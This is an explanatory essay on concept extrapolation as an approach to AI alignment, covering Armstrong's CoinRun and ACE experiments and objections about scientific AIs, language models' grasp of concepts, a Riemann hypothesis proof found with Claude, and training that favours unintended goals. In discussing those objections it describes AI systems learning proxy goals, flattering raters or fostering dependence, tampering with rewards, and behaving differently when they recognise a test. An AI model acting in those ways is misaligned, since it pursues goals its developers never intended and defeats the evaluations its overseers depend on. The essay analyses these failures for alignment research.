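Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* that some of the failures that worry alignment researchers would also prevent an AI from doing science. A scientist has to notice when a model no longer applies and when two hypotheses fit the same evidence. An AI that couldn't do this would be bad at research and so, he argues, couldn't improve itself rapidly and become an existential threat.

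On this argument, a scientifically capable AI playing CoinRun would notice the first level where the coin was not on the right. It would recognise that its past rewards fit two goals, treat both as plausible, and run an experiment or ask a person. The AI would be doing roughly what ACE did, but without a special training loss.

The objection is strong when it comes to noticing, and it gives a reason to expect the first stage of Armstrong's programme to become easier as AI improves. It helps less with finding the answer. No action earns a reward in the unlabelled levels, so trying both goals would not help the AI learn which one its designers meant. It could learn that only from a person or from other evidence about what people want.

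Dearnaley's argument also concerns AIs built as value learners, which try to find out what people want and act on their best estimate. This gives them a reason to ask people what they want. A standard CoinRun agent that had learned to go right would have no such reason, even if it realised that its designers had meant the coin. Armstrong makes the same distinction when he says that an AI may know what people would think best without doing it.

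### Concepts that language models already have

Most experiments on concept extrapolation start with a network that has to learn both features from images and labels. Large language models have already learned from huge amounts of human writing, and a person can tell one that "cow" refers to the animal. The zoologist and the land surveyor could each explain in a sentence what they meant, which would give the model the information missing from their identical labels.

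*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) treats this as a turning point. Its author argues that ten years ago people could not convey to a computer what their words meant and what they wanted, and now they can. One commenter on Armstrong's posts similarly argued that models trained on human writing should extend values about as far as people do, and become uncertain where people would.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* agrees that concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" correspond to something real in the range of characters, or personas, that a language model can adopt, and that developers can select for them fairly easily. But the post calls it risky to rely on this for superintelligent AI, because the theory of personas doesn't fully explain how models behave.

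Armstrong agrees that language models are good at discussing values once someone has described the situation correctly, but he thinks they are much worse at judging whether the description is right. He illustrated this with the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. In his version, a man seizes one of his "fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow can't be human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Anthropic's Claude recognized the similarity to the original story but treated the fellow as human, without raising the possibility that he was the chicken.

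Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading and says he meant it to be, since future AIs will also face misleading descriptions. A commenter replied that the model had only a few words to go on, whereas anyone present would have seen a chicken. Many people reading the same text would probably make the same mistake. Armstrong answered that a system for describing scenes would fail in other unfamiliar situations, and that self-driving cars, for example, still need human oversight for this reason. The chicken prompt shows how a description can hide the relevant feature, but a single prompt is weak evidence about what models can do in general.

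The objection weakens the case for methods like ACE when words are enough to specify the intended goal. It doesn't apply to cases such as tampered measurements, where everyone agrees what a good outcome is but nobody can see whether it happened. Training can also change which of its concepts a language model acts on. In the experiments on insecure code described earlier, some models began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, although nothing suggests that they had lost the concept of harm.

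### The Riemann hypothesis and strong generalisation

Armstrong also argues that current language models lack what he calls "strong generalisation", the ability to work and plan in unfamiliar situations without losing track of the goal, and that they will probably not develop it. In his view, they recombine vast amounts of training data, while engineers keep patching their failures and expert users guide them. This would explain why models do so well on benchmarks but still make mistakes that seem stupid to people.

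A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against this. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which was found with Claude, on 20 November 2026 (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Users of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and there was no earlier proof for a model to copy. Much of what mathematicians do would also count as recombining training data if this does.

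Alpöge's account is partly consistent with Armstrong's view that experts supply the direction. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But that final stage is hard to reconcile with the idea that the expert directs the model throughout.

The proof is much weaker evidence about values. Mathematics has an exact test of success, and a computer checked every step of this proof, but no comparable test can determine what "suffering" should mean for a new kind of mind. Armstrong's programme also doesn't depend on his claim about current models. He says that if AI does develop strong generalisation, the work becomes more urgent, because a method for values would have to be ready sooner.

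### Knowing a value and pursuing it

A researcher at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, raises a deeper objection in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*. The researcher argues that the main obstacle is that training can favour other goals even when an AI understands perfectly what its trainers want, and that the resulting errors don't correct themselves.

Suppose a model has learned from faulty data that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it uses this rule to design a bridge, its calculations will contradict one another or the simulated bridge will fail, so a capable model can find the mistake and stop using the rule. Now suppose training has taught a model to be kind but also to make people dependent on it. The model may notice the second tendency, but nothing in the outside world will fail as the bridge did, so whether the model tries to change that tendency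 depends on what it already values.

Humans are a similar example. People evolved a rush of adrenaline that helps them escape predators but can spoil an exam, and they try to control it because they want to pass. They also evolved a desire for sex, which once led reliably to children. After people invented contraception, most felt no need to change their desires to match what evolution had selected for.

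The objection also casts doubt on concept extrapolation's assumption that the intended feature fits every label. Human raters may sometimes reward flattery over honesty. An honest model would then score lower than one that flatters in those cases, so honesty would no longer be among the goals that best fit the training data. In the cow example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show cows on sand that someone carelessly labelled "camel". The ground classifier matches all 1,000 labels, but the animal classifier matches only 990. A method that requires both heads to match every label would push both away from classifying by animal.

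A few wrong labels don't always ruin the result. On ordinary Waterbirds, ACE with a minimum of 50% learned the background well even though a few labels were wrong for the background. But the flattery case is harder because the errors all favour the same alternative, and long training gives a capable AI many chances to benefit from them.

Armstrong agrees that better general abilities don't automatically bring better values. He proposes making the method for extending values part of an AI's goals from the start, so that its goals develop along with its understanding. He believes a good theory would let researchers test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as people do. The AI would then use the extended values as its goals, which would include avoiding known failures such as reward tampering.

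Armstrong and colleagues used a small version of this design in CoinRun, first learning a reward function for the coin and then using that function to train the agent. The two steps can fail separately. Even with a perfect reward function, the agent could learn a different goal if that goal earned the same reward in every level used to train it. In a game, researchers can check for this by moving the coin again and watching the agent. With a more capable AI, they would have to know which situations to test, and the AI might behave differently if it recognised the test.
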